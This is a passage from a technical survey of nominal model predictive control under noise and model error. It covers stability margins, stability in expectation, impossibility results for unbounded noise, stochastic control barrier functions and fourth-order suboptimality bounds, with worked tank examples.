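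The margin is still finite. A constant disturbance of −0.4 holds this plant at 3.014 forever, because the controller pushes the state up to 3.414 and the disturbance brings it back down. Upward disturbances cause problems at smaller magnitudes. With a constant disturbance of 0.05, the state settles at about 0.11, but a constant disturbance of 0.11 carries it past 0.655. The controller then pushes the state to about 3.5, it falls back, and the cycle repeats.

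### What δ means in practice

For these two examples, simple arithmetic gives δ or an upper limit on it. In general, the proof derives δ from functions such as r, which exist by continuity on a bounded region, but it does not give a numerical value. A value calculated by following the proof's steps also tends to be smaller than the true limit. For the tank, if the change in the terminal cost is bounded over the whole terminal set, the feasibility step alone certifies disturbances only up to 0.23, although the true limit is 1.

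The value of δ also depends on the starting region. Allan and colleagues explain that a larger region can either raise or lower δ. The plant has further to go before it leaves, but the model and the costs may be steeper further out. As the region grows without limit, δ may shrink to zero, so a single value may not work for all starting states.

The theorem thus explains why nominal MPC can work on plants that never match their models exactly, but an engineer needs a separate calculation to certify that a particular plant will withstand a particular disturbance.

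The theorem also assumes that the model leaves the disturbance out. In some applications the controller could include a forecast of the disturbance in its predictions, such as wind speeds that a laser sensor measures ahead of a turbine. *Model predictive control of linear systems with preview information* (Baldivieso Monasterios and Trodden, 2018) shows that, for linear systems, including the forecast undermines the standard proof. If the model contains a constant disturbance, such as a steady inflow, the target is no longer an equilibrium, and the terminal law may not keep the predicted state in the terminal set. The paper's remedy is to shift the costs and the terminal set to the equilibrium implied by the last forecast value. The state then ends in a region around the target whose size depends on how much the forecast changes from one step to the next.

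### Why the theorem excludes hard state constraints

McAllister describes input limits as physical, since a valve cannot open beyond 100%, while state limits usually reflect what the operator wants, such as a minimum product concentration. A disturbance can push the plant past a state limit whatever the controller does.

If the optimisation includes a hard state limit when this happens, it may have no admissible plan, and a failsafe routine has to take over. A small disturbance can also invalidate a plan at a later step, as in the obstacle example. This problem doesn't affect the terminal constraint, because the appended move creates slack at the end of the plan, but nothing creates similar slack before the end.

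Allan and colleagues therefore use soft state constraints. With a sufficiently steep penalty, the optimiser chooses a plan that exceeds a limit only if every admissible plan does. With soft constraints, the controller still has an input to apply after a violation and can bring the plant back within its limits over the next few steps. If even small violations are undesirable, the designer can set the soft limits slightly inside the real ones. Some state limits need no enforcement because they are physically impossible to violate, such as the requirement that the volume in a tank not be negative.

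One of nominal MPC's three guarantees, constraint satisfaction, therefore carries over only in part. The optimisation still has a solution, the inputs stay within their limits and the state stays near the target, but the theorem does not guarantee that the plant respects its state limits.

### Convergence to the target despite a wrong model

If an additive disturbance persists, a stability proof can at best bound the system's final distance from the target. A wrong pump gain does less harm because the prediction error disappears at the target.

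Kuntz and Rawlings add three conditions to those of the previous theorem and prove that the plant converges to the target itself. The target must be an equilibrium for every value of the parameter error θ, the plant equation must be continuously differentiable in the state and input, and the stage and terminal costs must be quadratic. Under these conditions, for every starting region there is a δ > 0 such that the distance from the target shrinks exponentially whenever |θ| ≤ δ, even if θ changes from step to step.

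The reason lies in how fast the two competing terms vanish. Near the target, the prediction error is at most proportional to |x|. With quadratic costs, it adds at most c(θ)|x|² to the cost of the shifted plan, where c(θ) shrinks to zero with |θ|. The guaranteed fall is at least a|x|² for some fixed a > 0. Together,

V(x+) ≤ V(x) − (a − c(θ))|x|²

If c(θ) is less than a, the cost falls at every state except the target. The square-root plant of the previous section fails because its added term shrinks only in proportion to |x|. For costs that are not quadratic, Kuntz and Rawlings explicitly require that, for some fixed size of parameter error, the ratio of the added term to the guaranteed fall stay below 1 as the state approaches the target.

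The tank meets all these conditions. Its range of convergence, from −1 to 2.236, is far wider than the theorem's unspecified δ would suggest.

The standard proof does not apply to Kuntz and Rawlings's similar example with a gain of 0.6, because the example's terminal cost of ½x² is too small to satisfy the decrease condition. They found the example's range, −1 < θ < 7/3, by calculating the change in the optimal cost directly.

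Differentiability is sufficient but not necessary. Kuntz and Rawlings add the term ½|x| sin(2π/x) to a plant of this kind. The term oscillates ever faster as x approaches zero, and the plant is not differentiable there. The system still converges exponentially under their controller for |θ| ≤ 0.5.

The condition on the equilibrium is more restrictive. It holds for stock control and for vehicles that drive to a fixed position, but it fails for a tank with an unmodelled leak. The controller must then estimate the new equilibrium, typically by adding a disturbance model. The plant converges only if the equilibrium depends continuously on the parameters, the parameters eventually stop changing and the estimation errors vanish.

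### Stability in expectation

So far δ and the final distance have depended on the worst disturbance. If the disturbance is random and usually small, the worst case is a poor guide to typical behaviour. Suppose the tank's disturbance is 1 or −1, each with probability 0.5%, and zero otherwise. The input-to-state bound allows a final distance of 1.618 because a long run of 1s is possible, but the disturbance's standard deviation is only 0.1.

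McAllister and Rawlings (2022), in *The Stochastic Robustness of Nominal and Stochastic Model Predictive Control*, define a matching form of stability. They assume that the disturbances are bounded, independent from step to step and identically distributed with mean zero. A closed loop is stable in expectation if there are functions β and σ of the same kind as in input-to-state stability such that

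E|x(k)| ≤ β(|x(0)|, k) + σ(E|w|²)

for every starting state in an invariant region and every step k. Here E denotes the expected value, and E|w|² is the variance of w, summed over its components. The same β and σ must work for every zero-mean distribution on the assumed set of disturbances, so the bound depends on the distribution only through its variance.

For the tank, one can take expected values in the sum of past disturbances. Since E|w| is never more than the standard deviation s,

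E|x(k)| ≤ 0.382^k |x(0)| + 1.618s

With s = 0.1, the expected distance ends below 0.162, a tenth of the worst-case figure.

McAllister and Rawlings prove that input-to-state stability on a bounded invariant region implies stability in expectation for such disturbances. They start from the inequality V(x+) ≤ V(x) − ℓ + r(|w|) and average over w. The difficulty is that the average of r(|w|) could depend on more than the variance. If r(|w|) = |w|⁴, for instance, two distributions with the same variance can have very different averages. But if |w| never exceeds 1, then |w|⁴ ≤ |w|², so the average of r is at most the variance.

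The general proof makes the same argument for any r, using a concave function that bounds r from above on a bounded interval. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a concave function is at most its value at the average, and the average of |w| is at most the standard deviation. The optimal cost therefore falls on average, except for a term that vanishes with the variance. This step fails for unbounded noise because such a concave function may not exist on an infinite interval.

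The theorem of Allan and colleagues therefore implies that nominal MPC is stable in expectation for any disturbance that stays within δ. McAllister and Rawlings obtain the same kind of bound for the expected stage cost, which often reflects the operator's goals better than the distance from the target does. Both bounds hold even though the optimiser does not use the distribution of the disturbance.

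### Multiplicative noise

The reverse implication fails. McAllister and Rawlings give the example

x+ = (0.9 + w)x, with w equal to −0.2, 0 or 0.2 and mean zero

This equation describes the loop with its controller included. If w is 0.2 at every step, the state grows by 10% per step without limit, so the loop is not input-to-state stable. The expected square of the state still shrinks by at least 15% per step, because its next value is (0.81 + E|w|²)x², which is at most 0.85x². If the three values of w are equally likely, ten growth steps in a row have a probability of 1 in 59,049 and multiply the state by only 2.6.

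Stronger noise makes the notions of stability differ more. Let w be 0.5 or −0.5 with equal probability, so each step multiplies the state by 1.4 or 0.4. The nominal model, x+ = 0.9x, is still stable. One step of each kind multiplies the state by 0.56, and both kinds occur equally often in the long run, so the state tends to zero with probability one. The expected distance also shrinks, by a factor of 0.9 per step. But the expected squared distance grows by a factor of 0.81 + 0.25 = 1.06 per step.

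After 100 steps, the state in a typical run has shrunk to less than a trillionth of its starting value, while the mean square has grown 339-fold. The growth comes from runs in which the factor 1.4 occurs in about nine of every ten steps. These runs are so rare that thousands of simulated runs would almost certainly include none, so the simulated average would fall even though the true mean square grows. With a quadratic stage cost, the expected cost grows at the same rate as the mean square.

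The general case with w = ±s at equal odds has four different limits:

| Requirement | Holds for s below |
|---|---|
| Every possible sequence leads to the target | 0.1 |
| The expected squared distance tends to zero | 0.436 |
| The expected distance tends to zero | 1 |
| The state tends to zero with probability one | 1.345 |

Calling such a loop stable therefore means little unless one specifies which of these properties is meant. The nominal model is the same in all four rows, and one cannot infer the limits from it.

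### Large but rare disturbances

Some rare disturbances, such as equipment breakdowns, lost measurements or sudden large orders, are too large for any δ. The previous theorems limit the size of every disturbance, so they do not cover these. McAllister (2021) limits their probability instead. Suppose that a large disturbance occurs in each step with probability ε, independently of the past, and that the model is otherwise exact.

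The analysis needs two assumptions. The optimisation must have a solution after every possible disturbance, and a large disturbance must not raise the optimal cost by more than b1ℓ + b2, where ℓ is the current stage cost and b1 and b2 are constants. In an undisturbed step the cost falls by at least ℓ. Averaging over the two cases gives

E[V(x+)] ≤ V(x) − (1 − ε − b1ε)ℓ + b2ε

If ε is less than 1/(1 + b1), the factor in brackets is positive, so the expected cost falls whenever the stage cost is large enough. When the stage and optimal costs grow like a power of the distance from the target, the expected distance eventually falls below a bound that shrinks to zero as ε does. A related bound on the average stage cost also holds for economic objectives, such as operating profit, for which the target need not be stable.

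In the dissertation, McAllister gives an example close to the tank:

x+ = x + u + 2w, with |u| ≤ 1 and w equal to 0 or 1

The control law is −0.6x, cut off at the input limits. Each disturbance adds 2 to the level, and the controller can remove only 1 per step. If disturbances have any probability ε > 0 at each step, a run long enough to push the level past any given height eventually occurs, so no worst-case bound exists. On average, though, disturbances add 2ε per step, which the controller can offset if ε is below 0.5.

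The inequality above gives the same limit when x² replaces V. At levels above 5/3, an undisturbed step lowers x² by 2x − 1, and a disturbed step raises it by 2x + 1. The rise equals the fall in an undisturbed step plus 2, so b1 = 1 and ε must be below 1/2.

McAllister simulated this loop starting from a level of 30. With ε = 0.4, the average and the 95th percentile over 1,000 runs both fell and then settled at constant values. The same happened with ε = 0.48, but with ε = 0.52 both kept growing.

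The assumption that the optimisation always has a solution is easier to satisfy in production scheduling, McAllister's main application, than in some others. Disturbances there cannot violate the constraints, which express only physical facts such as non-negative stock, and a long horizon leaves time to recover from any setback. But order backlogs have no upper limit, so rare, very large backlogs could dominate the expected value or even make it infinite. For such cases, McAllister proves a weaker bound on the distance, which holds at each step with any chosen probability below one.

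The assumption fails for the tank with its terminal set, because a single disturbance of 2 can push the level out of the feasible set. The theorem would apply only if the designer removed the terminal constraint, as in McAllister's example, where the control law exists at every level.

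## Impossibility results for noise without a bound

Most of the proofs in the previous section assume that disturbances never exceed a fixed size. Gaussian noise has no such limit, which makes some guarantees impossible for any controller, including any modification of nominal MPC and even a controller that uses the exact noise distribution and has unlimited computing power.

### Hard state limits

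Suppose a plant must stay inside a safe set, and that at every step, whatever the controller does, it has a chance of at least ε of leaving. It survives the first step with probability at most 1 − ε. If it survives, the same limit applies to the second step, and so on. The probability of staying inside for T steps is therefore at most

(1 − ε)^T

which tends to zero as T grows, however small ε is.

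Suppose the tank x+ = x + u + w has Gaussian noise with standard deviation s, and the safe set is its feasible set, |x| ≤ 3.618. No controller can do better than return the level to the middle at every step, in which case the level leaves the set only when |w| exceeds 3.618. For s = 1, this happens with probability ε = 0.0003 at each step. Over 10,000 steps, about a week at one step per minute, the chance of staying inside is at most 5%. For s = 0.5, ε falls to about 5 × 10⁻¹³, and a pump strong enough to return the level to the middle at every step would keep it inside for about four million years on average. A permanent guarantee is impossible in both cases, but the time to the first violation depends very strongly on the ratio of the noise to the size of the safe set.

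Mestres, Werner and colleagues (2025) state in *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* that, under unbounded noise in general, the plant leaves the safe set in finite time with probability one. This requires a single ε > 0 such that the chance of leaving is at least ε at every step. Such an ε exists for a bounded safe set with additive Gaussian noise, but may not exist for an unbounded safe set. For example, suppose a tank's level only has to stay above zero, and the pump adds 1 per step against noise with s = 1. A tank that starts at 3 then has a better than 99.7% chance of never running dry, because the chance of running dry at the next step falls as the level rises.

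*Stability and performance of stochastic predictive control* (Chatterjee and Lygeros, 2013) shows that for a scalar linear plant with Gaussian noise, the state leaves every bounded set infinitely often with probability one under any feedback policy. This rules out even the weaker guarantee that the state eventually stays within some bounded set, however large. No bounded set is robustly invariant, so the real plant can always leave a terminal set that is invariant for the nominal model.

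Averages can remain bounded even when the noise is unbounded. If the tank's pump had no limit, the control law u = −0.618x would hold the variance of the level at 1.17s², even though the level would eventually exceed any fixed bound. Ordinary input-to-state stability does not capture this, because its bound depends on the largest disturbance so far, which grows without limit. *Input-to-State Stability in Probability* (Culbertson, Cosner and colleagues, 2023) generalises the notion to unbounded random disturbances and gives Lyapunov conditions for it.

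In *Robust and Stochastic MPC*, Mayne (2015) accepts that under unbounded noise, state and terminal limits can hold only on average or with a stated probability (a chance constraint). He insists, however, that input limits must always hold in process control.

### An optimum on the limit

Nominal MPC can do much worse than the general bound requires. Suppose the tank overflows above level 1, the operator wants it as full as possible, and pumping carries no penalty. The optimiser then plans a next level of exactly 1, and the actual level is 1 + w. If the noise w is continuous and symmetric about zero, the tank overflows with probability one half. At the next step the pump corrects the error, the optimiser again plans for exactly 1, and the probability of overflow is again one half. The probability of ten steps without an overflow is therefore 1 in 1,024.

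Reducing the noise makes the overflows smaller but no less frequent. With Gaussian noise, half of all steps end in an overflow however small s is, and the average overflow is 0.8s. Symmetric bounded noise gives the same frequency. The frequency of overflows jumps from zero to one half as soon as there is any noise, whereas stability degrades gradually under small disturbances, as the previous section showed.

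For a linear plant with zero-mean noise, the average next state is the nominal prediction, so requiring the limit to hold on average adds nothing to the constraint nominal MPC already imposes.

A margin makes overflow less likely. If the noise has standard deviation s = 0.1 and the optimiser plans for a level of 0.9 instead of 1, the tank overflows in 16% of steps. Planning for 0.8 reduces this to 2.3%, and planning for 0.7 reduces it to 0.13%. With Gaussian noise, no margin reduces it to zero.

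### Limited inputs on an unstable plant

State limits are not the only casualty. If the plant is unstable and its input limited, even the average squared distance from the target grows without bound. Consider

x+ = 1.1x + u + w, with |u| ≤ 1

Without control, the state grows by 10% per step. At x = 10 the growth is 1, which the maximum input exactly cancels. Beyond 10, the state moves away even under the maximum input, and only a favorable disturbance can bring it back.

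Gaussian noise eventually carries the state past 10 from any starting point, but bounded noise need not. If |w| ≤ 0.5, a controller that pushes back as hard as needed, up to its limit, keeps |x| ≤ 5 forever, because 1.1 × 5 − 1 + 0.5 = 5.

A short calculation shows that no controller can prevent the damage. Let y = x − 10. Since u is never below −1, every controller satisfies y(k+1) ≥ 1.1y(k) + w(k). Applying this repeatedly gives

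y(k) ≥ 1.1^k [y(0) + w(0)/1.1 + w(1)/1.1² + … + w(k−1)/1.1^k]

The noise terms in the bracket add up to a Gaussian variable whose standard deviation approaches 2.18s. Starting from x = 0, where y(0) = −10, the bracket ends up positive if that sum exceeds 10. For s = 1, this has a probability of about 2.3 in a million, and in those runs the state grows exponentially whatever the controller does.

These rare runs dominate the mean square. The squared state grows by a factor of 1.21 per step in such a run, so its expected value over all runs exceeds a million after 150 steps, even if the controller performs perfectly in every other run. Divergence is also certain in the long run, because at every step until the plant escapes, it has at least a 2.3 in a million chance of escaping, upwards from a positive state or downwards from a negative one.

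The general result covers linear plants x+ = Ax + Bu + w. The eigenvalues of the matrix A are the factors by which the uncontrolled plant multiplies its state in particular directions. If the plant has one state, the only eigenvalue is the coefficient of x. Ramponi (2012), in *On mean square boundedness of stochastic linear systems with bounded controls*, reports that bounded inputs cannot keep the mean square of the state bounded if the noise is unbounded and at least one eigenvalue has magnitude greater than 1.

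### Marginally stable plants

Bounded inputs are enough when the plant does not amplify its own state. The tank is the simplest case, since its uncontrolled level neither grows nor decays. Ramponi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2009), in *Attaining mean square boundedness of a marginally stable stochastic linear system*, prove that some policy with bounded inputs keeps the mean square bounded under these conditions:

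- No eigenvalue of A lies outside the unit circle.
- Eigenvalues on the circle have a full set of eigenvectors, so the uncontrolled, noise-free state stays bounded.
- The input can influence every part of the state that does not decay by itself.
- The disturbances are independent with mean zero, and their fourth moments, E|w|⁴, stay below a common bound.
- The input limit is large enough compared with the average size of the noise.

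The noise need not be Gaussian or have the same distribution at every step. The policy may have to plan several inputs in a row from one measurement, though never more than the number of state variables.

For the tank, the proof uses the law that subtracts r from the level's distance to the target, or all of it if the distance is less than r. Beyond r, the input reduces |x| by r and the noise adds at most E|w| on average, so

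E|x+| − |x| ≤ −(r − E|w|)

If r exceeds E|w|, the distance falls on average whenever it is large. That alone does not bound its mean square, because the average fall does not increase with distance and a few very large jumps could outweigh it. The fourth-moment condition limits those jumps, so a 1999 theorem by Pemantle and Rosenthal bounds the mean square. With r = 1 and Gaussian noise, r exceeds E|w| when s < 1.25.

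That threshold comes from the method of proof. When the level is far above the target, positive and negative disturbances cancel on average, so the expected fall is nearly r however noisy the plant is. Ramponi and colleagues simulated a four-state plant 1,000 times and found that inputs smaller than their condition requires also stabilised it. The 2012 paper by Ramponi confirms that any nonzero input limit suffices for marginally stable plants in general, with a policy that needs only bounded memory.

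Chatterjee and Lygeros distinguish four cases for bounded inputs and Gaussian noise. Together with the impossibility result, they give this picture:

| Eigenvalues of A | Example | Mean square under bounded inputs |
|---|---|---|
| All inside the unit circle | x+ = 0.9x + u + w | Bounded under every policy |
| Some on the circle, with a full set of eigenvectors | x+ = x + u + w | Bounded under a suitable policy |
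| Some on the circle, without a full set | A cart driven by a force, with position and speed as its state | Open in 2013 |
| At least one outside | x+ = 1.1x + u + w | Unbounded under every policy |

Without noise, the cart is easy to control. Ramponi and colleagues cite a 1997 theorem by Yang and colleagues that bounded inputs can bring a noise-free linear plant to its target from every starting state if and only if no eigenvalue lies outside the unit circle and the input can influence every part of the state that does not decay. A designer who checks only the nominal model would therefore treat the cart and the tank alike.

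For some marginally stable plants, including the tank, Chatterjee and Lygeros also prove that large excursions are rare if the input limit is high enough. At any given time, the probability that the state is further than r from the target falls exponentially with r, at a rate that does not slow over time. The state still leaves every bounded set infinitely often.

### Safety filters and control barrier functions

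A safety filter is a layer between a controller and the plant. It lets the proposed input through if the input is safe and otherwise replaces it with the nearest safe one. Many filters judge safety with a control barrier function h, which is positive or zero in the safe set and negative outside. In discrete time, the filter accepts an input u only if

h(f(x, u)) ≥ αh(x), for a fixed α between 0 and 1

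If the model is exact, h(x(k)) is at least α^k h(x(0)), so a plant that starts in the safe set never leaves it. The filter predicts only one step ahead, so it needs much less computation than MPC with a long horizon. But the guarantee depends on the same assumption that the next state equals the predicted one.

For the tank that overflows above 1, let h = 1 − x and α = 0.5. At a level of 0.6, h is 0.4, so the predicted next level may not exceed 0.8. If the controller's input would add 0.5, the filter reduces it to 0.2. With noise, if the controller's input always exceeds the filter's limit, h follows h+ = 0.5h − w. In the long run h fluctuates symmetrically about zero, so the filtered tank overflows half the time, as it did under nominal MPC.

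### A false claim of permanent safety

In continuous time, noise usually takes the form of Brownian motion, a continuous random path whose change over a time t is Gaussian with variance t. Clark (2020) adapted barrier functions to this setting in *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems*, published in *Automatica* in 2021. For an exact model, the continuous-time condition dh/dt ≥ −h limits how fast h may fall. Clark replaced dh/dt with the drift of h, its average rate of change, and stated in Theorem 3 that the plant then stays in the safe set forever with probability one.

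*Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (So, Clark and Fan, 2023) refutes the theorem with a plant that has no input and follows a Brownian motion. The safe set is x ≥ 0 and the barrier function is h = x. The drift is zero, which is greater than −x for every positive x, so the theorem's condition holds. Yet a Brownian motion that starts at 1 has a 32% chance of reaching zero by time 1 and a 92% chance by time 100, and it eventually crosses zero with probability one.

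The error is in an induction over the intervals between the times when h crosses a chosen threshold. The proof shows that h stays above a comparison process on each interval, then moves to the next. This establishes the result for all time only if the intervals cover all time. But once a Brownian path reaches a level, it crosses that level infinitely often in any period immediately afterwards, however short. In the counterexample, all the crossing times after the starting time coincide, so the induction does not extend beyond that moment.

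So and colleagues list five later papers that used the claim. In a 2025 reply in *Automatica*, Clark agreed that Theorem 3 is incorrect.

Another of Clark's theorems survives, though its original proof used the same induction. It concerns reciprocal barrier functions such as B = 1/h, which grow to infinity at the edge of the safe set. So and colleagues gave a new proof by a different method, and Clark later published a corrected one. In terms of h, the reciprocal version requires

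drift of h ≥ σ²/h − h²a(h)

where σ is the intensity of the noise in h and a is an increasing function with a(0) = 0. The first term dominates near the edge. With σ = 1, the plant needs a drift of about 10 away from the edge at h = 0.1, and about 100 at h = 0.01. *Safety-Critical Control of Stochastic Systems using Stochastic Control Barrier Functions* (2021) likewise notes that the inputs must be unbounded at the safety boundary. No real actuator can satisfy this if the noise persists up to the edge.

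Unlimited force is not sufficient to keep the plant from the edge either. So et al. prove that with σ = 1 and a drift of 1/√h, which also grows to infinity at the edge, the plant has a positive probability of reaching the edge. A drift of 1/(2h) or more prevents this.

The surviving theorem requires continuous time. A Brownian path must approach the edge of the safe set before it can cross, and a controller that acts without delay can push back harder and harder as the path gets closer. A digital controller acts only at sampling times, and between them the noise can carry the plant from the middle of the safe set to the outside. The bound (1 − ε)^T then applies even if the actuator has no limits.

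### Safety for a finite time

A barrier function can still bound the probability of leaving within a stated time. Nishimura and Hoshino (2022), in *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems With Quantitative Evaluation of Probability*, propose a version for continuous time. In discrete time, Mazouz, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2025), in *Piecewise Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems*, use a function B that measures danger instead of safety. It is never negative, at least 1 everywhere outside the safe set, and at most η at the start. From every safe state, the controller must ensure that

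E[B(x+)] ≤ B(x) + β

Now stop the clock for each run at the moment it leaves the safe set. The expected value of B rises by at most β per step, so after N steps it is at most η + βN. Every run that has left contributes at least 1 to this average, and the others contribute at least 0. Therefore

probability of leaving within N steps ≤ η + βN

When β = 0, the values of B form a supermartingale, meaning the expected next value never exceeds the present one. The general argument allows a small upward drift, so the bound weakens with time.

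The choice of B determines how useful the bound is. For the tank with s = 0.1, started at zero under its usual control law, B = (x/3.618)² gives a β of 0.00076 and a probability of at most 7.6% of leaving the feasible set within 100 steps. After 1,309 steps the bound exceeds 1 and gives no information. With the same controller and plant, B = (x/3.618)⁴ lowers the bound for 100 steps to 0.02%.

Recent methods therefore search for a good barrier function. Fushimi, Hoshino and Nishimura (2025), in *Safety-Critical Control for Discrete-time Stochastic Systems with Flexible Safe Bounds*, use affine and quadratic functions. Mazouz and colleagues divide the safe set into cells and assign one value of B and one input to each. The expected value of B then becomes a weighted sum over cells, and a linear program computes the barrier and the controller together to minimise η + βN. As the cells shrink,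 the bound becomes at least as good as the best bound from any continuous barrier function.

Mazouz and colleagues add that setting β = 0 extends the method to an infinite horizon. This extension gives no safety guarantee in the case they study, a bounded safe set with Gaussian noise, because the plant eventually leaves the set with probability one. No valid barrier can therefore have η below 1.

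Mestres and colleagues put the probability into the one-step condition instead. At each safe state, the filter must choose an input for which h(x+) ≥ αh(x) holds with probability at least 1 − δ. The plant then stays safe for H steps with probability at least (1 − δ)^H, which has the same form as the upper limit at the start of this section. For this bound to guarantee a 95% probability of safety over 1,000 steps, δ must be no more than about 0.00005. Checking the condition exactly requires the noise distribution, so they offer substitutes based on the mean, the variance or recorded samples. If only the mean and variance are known, the expected value of h(x+) − αh(x) must be at least three standard deviations above zero for δ = 0.1, compared with 1.3 for a Gaussian variable.

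The paper tests these filters on a simulated four-legged robot in a corridor one metre wide. With δ = 0.1 and 20 steps, the theory guarantees only a 12% chance of staying inside, but the simulated robot stayed inside far more often. When the noise is too strong, no input satisfies the filter's condition. This happened at a noise level of 0.03 for the version that uses only the mean and at 0.16 for the version that also uses the variance. A martingale-based filter from *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (Cosner, Culbertson and colleagues, 2023) still found inputs at noise levels up to 0.25, but it did not achieve the prescribed level of safety in this test.

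Mestres and colleagues also sent a real robot along a three-metre course with a slippery, sideways-sloping ramp. The robot consistently left the safe corridor both without a filter and with one that assumed zero disturbance. With a filter based on 5,000 recorded steps, it stayed inside in four of five runs.

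## Proofs of how much performance is lost

A controller that keeps a plant stable and inside its limits may still have a higher expected cost than necessary. Noise adds some cost under any controller, because even the best one can correct a disturbance only after the disturbance has acted. The excess cost from ignoring noise is therefore the expected cost under the nominal controller minus the lowest expected cost that any controller could achieve on the same noisy plant.

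Excess cost is separate from stability and safety. For example, the nominal controller for an unconstrained linear plant with Gaussian noise can have zero excess cost even though the state eventually leaves every bounded set.

### When ignoring noise costs nothing

Take the tank x+ = x + u + w without its input limit. The noise has mean zero and variance s², and it is independent from step to step. Suppose the expected cost from the next step onwards is p(x+)² + c, for some constants p and c. The best input now minimises

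½(x² + u²) + E[p(x + u + w)²] + c

The expected value expands to

p(x + u)² + 2p(x + u)E[w] + pE[w²]

The middle term is zero because the noise has mean zero. The last term is ps², which does not depend on u. The rest is what the controller would minimise without noise, so the noise does not change the best input. The resulting cost is again a quadratic plus a constant, so the same argument applies one step earlier.

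The best law for the tank is therefore still u = −0.618x, and the noise adds 0.809s² to the cost of each step. *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Mania, Tu and Recht, 2019) gives the general formula for a linear plant with quadratic costs. If the lowest noise-free cost from x is xᵀPx and each noise component has variance s², the lowest average cost per step is s² times the sum of the diagonal entries of P. The noise does not change the best law, a result called the certainty-equivalence principle. Nominal MPC with the LQR cost as its terminal cost computes this law when no limit is active, so its excess cost is then zero.

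The principle holds only with feedback. Under a fixed list of inputs, the effects of noise would accumulate and, after 100 steps, add 50s² to the cost of a single step, compared with 0.809s² under feedback.

The principle extends to LQG control, where the controller can only estimate the state. Doyle's fragile controllers are therefore optimal for the plant they were designed for, even though some tolerate almost no modeling error.

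For nonlinear plants, Bozkurt, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Sub-optimality bounds for certainty equivalent policies in partially observed systems*, bound the loss from treating an estimate as the true state. Their controller applies the law that would be best if it measured the state exactly. When the dynamics and the stage cost change at most in proportion to changes in the state, the bound is proportional to the estimation error. They also note that such a controller never accepts a higher stage cost to get a measurement, because it acts as if it already knew the state. If measurements add little to the stage cost, a controller that sometimes takes one may do better.

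Multiplicative noise breaks the argument because its variance depends on the input. In the tank with the radio link, four in five commands arrive, and

E[(x + bu)²] = (x + 0.8u)² + 0.16u²

The averaged model x+ = x + 0.8u omits the last term, which acts as an extra penalty on pumping. The model therefore gives a gain of 0.677 instead of the best gain, 0.618, which raises the expected cost by 0.6%. The best gain equals that of a tank that loses no packets only because the uncontrolled level neither grows nor decays.

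Shin, Na and Anitescu (2022), in *Near-Optimal Performance of Stochastic Predictive Control*, explain why the linear case with additive noise is convenient. Without certainty equivalence or some other special structure, finding the best decisions generally means planning for every possible realisation of the noise, and the number of scenarios grows exponentially with the horizon.

### The fourth-order theorem

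Most nonlinear plants lack that structure, but ignoring small noise on them can still lose very little performance. Messerer, Baumgärtner and colleagues (2024), in *Fourth-order suboptimality of nominal model predictive control in the presence of uncertainty*, consider a plant x+ = f(x, u, σw), where w has mean zero and unit variance and σ sets the noise level. They prove that the nominal input differs from the best one by an amount of order σ², and that the excess cost is of order σ⁴. When the noise is small enough, halving it therefore cuts the excess cost to about a sixteenth.

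The theorem assumes that the model and the costs are smooth, that the noise is bounded and independent from step to step, and that the problem has no constraints. It also assumes that, at every step and every noise level considered, there is a single best input and the cost curves upwards around it. The horizon is finite and shrinks as time passes, which separates the loss caused by ignoring noise from the loss caused by a short horizon.

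The proof is a Taylor expansion in σ. Let Qσ(x, u) be the expected cost of applying u at x and acting optimally afterwards. For small σ,

Qσ(x, u) = Q0(x, u) + σ²q(x, u) + terms of higher order

There is no term linear in σ because a disturbance's first-order effect is proportional to w, which averages to zero. Messerer and colleagues prove this by working backwards from the terminal cost, which does not depend on the noise.

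The nominal input minimises Q0, so the slope of Q0 there is zero. The slope of Qσ at the same input is about σ²q′, where q′ is the derivative of q with respect to u. If Q″ is the curvature of Q0 in u, the minimum of Qσ lies at a distance of about σ²|q′|/Q″. Near its minimum, a smooth cost rises only with the square of the distance, so the nominal input costs about

½Q″ × (σ²q′/Q″)² = σ⁴q′²/(2Q″)

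more than the best one. Over a fixed number of steps, these losses add up to a larger multiple of σ⁴.

A one-step example shows the orders. Suppose pumping adds no cost and a level y has cost e^y − y, so that overfilling the tank has a higher cost than underfilling it by the same amount. Without noise, the best level is 0, with a cost of 1. If the disturbance is σ or −σ with equal probability, the best target is −ln(cosh σ), or about −σ²/2.

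| σ | Best planned level | Unavoidable cost of the noise | Excess cost of planning for 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.0050 | 0.0050 | 0.0000125 |
| 0.2 | −0.0199 | 0.0199 | 0.000199 |
| 0.4 | −0.0780 | 0.0780 | 0.00312 |

Doubling the noise multiplies the excess cost by about 16 but the unavoidable cost by only about 4. Even at σ = 0.4, knowing the noise distribution would reduce the total cost by an amount equal to just 4% of the unavoidable cost.

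Messerer and colleagues name a 1971 paper by Wendell Fleming as a forerunner. Fleming obtained similar results for small noise in continuous time, under different assumptions and with a different proof.

### Where the relationship breaks down

Messerer and colleagues tested the theorem on an unstable plant with one state, dx/dt = x + x³ + u. They divided two seconds into ten steps and at each step added a disturbance of σ or −σ with equal probability. The stage cost was 5x² + u² plus a penalty with a slope of about 10 for states below −0.1, with its corner rounded to keep the cost smooth.

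With two possible disturbances per step, there are 1,024 disturbance sequences, few enough to compare the nominal controller exactly with the best policy. The team computed the best policy by optimising over the whole tree of possible futures. For the nominal controller, they followed every branch and solved the deterministic problem again at each state.

For small σ, the difference in inputs grew as σ² and the excess cost as σ⁴, as the theorem predicts. At σ = 0.05 the two costs were barely distinguishable on a graph. Near σ = 0.1 this scaling no longer held for the larger starting states. Disturbances of that size can push a state near the target to the penalised limit at −0.1, where the penalty's curvature is 50 times that of 5x². The higher-order terms of the Taylor expansion therefore matter even for modest noise.

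An unsmoothed corner in the cost function changes the exponent with which the excess cost grows as noise increases. Suppose each unit of level below a tank's limit costs 1 in lost storage, each unit above it costs 9 in overflow, and pumping is free. The nominal controller aims exactly for the limit. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation s, the best controller aims 1.28s lower, where the probability of overflow is 10%. The expected cost per step is 4.0s under the nominal controller and 1.8s under the best one. The excess cost is therefore proportional to s, and the nominal controller's expected cost is 2.3 times that of the best controller, however small the noise is.

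Messerer and colleagues conclude that controllers that account for uncertainty can significantly outperform nominal MPC only when disturbances are large or constraints matter. Their theorem supports this for smooth problems, but it does not give the noise level at which a disturbance counts as large, which depends on the derivatives of the model and the costs.

### Wrong parameters

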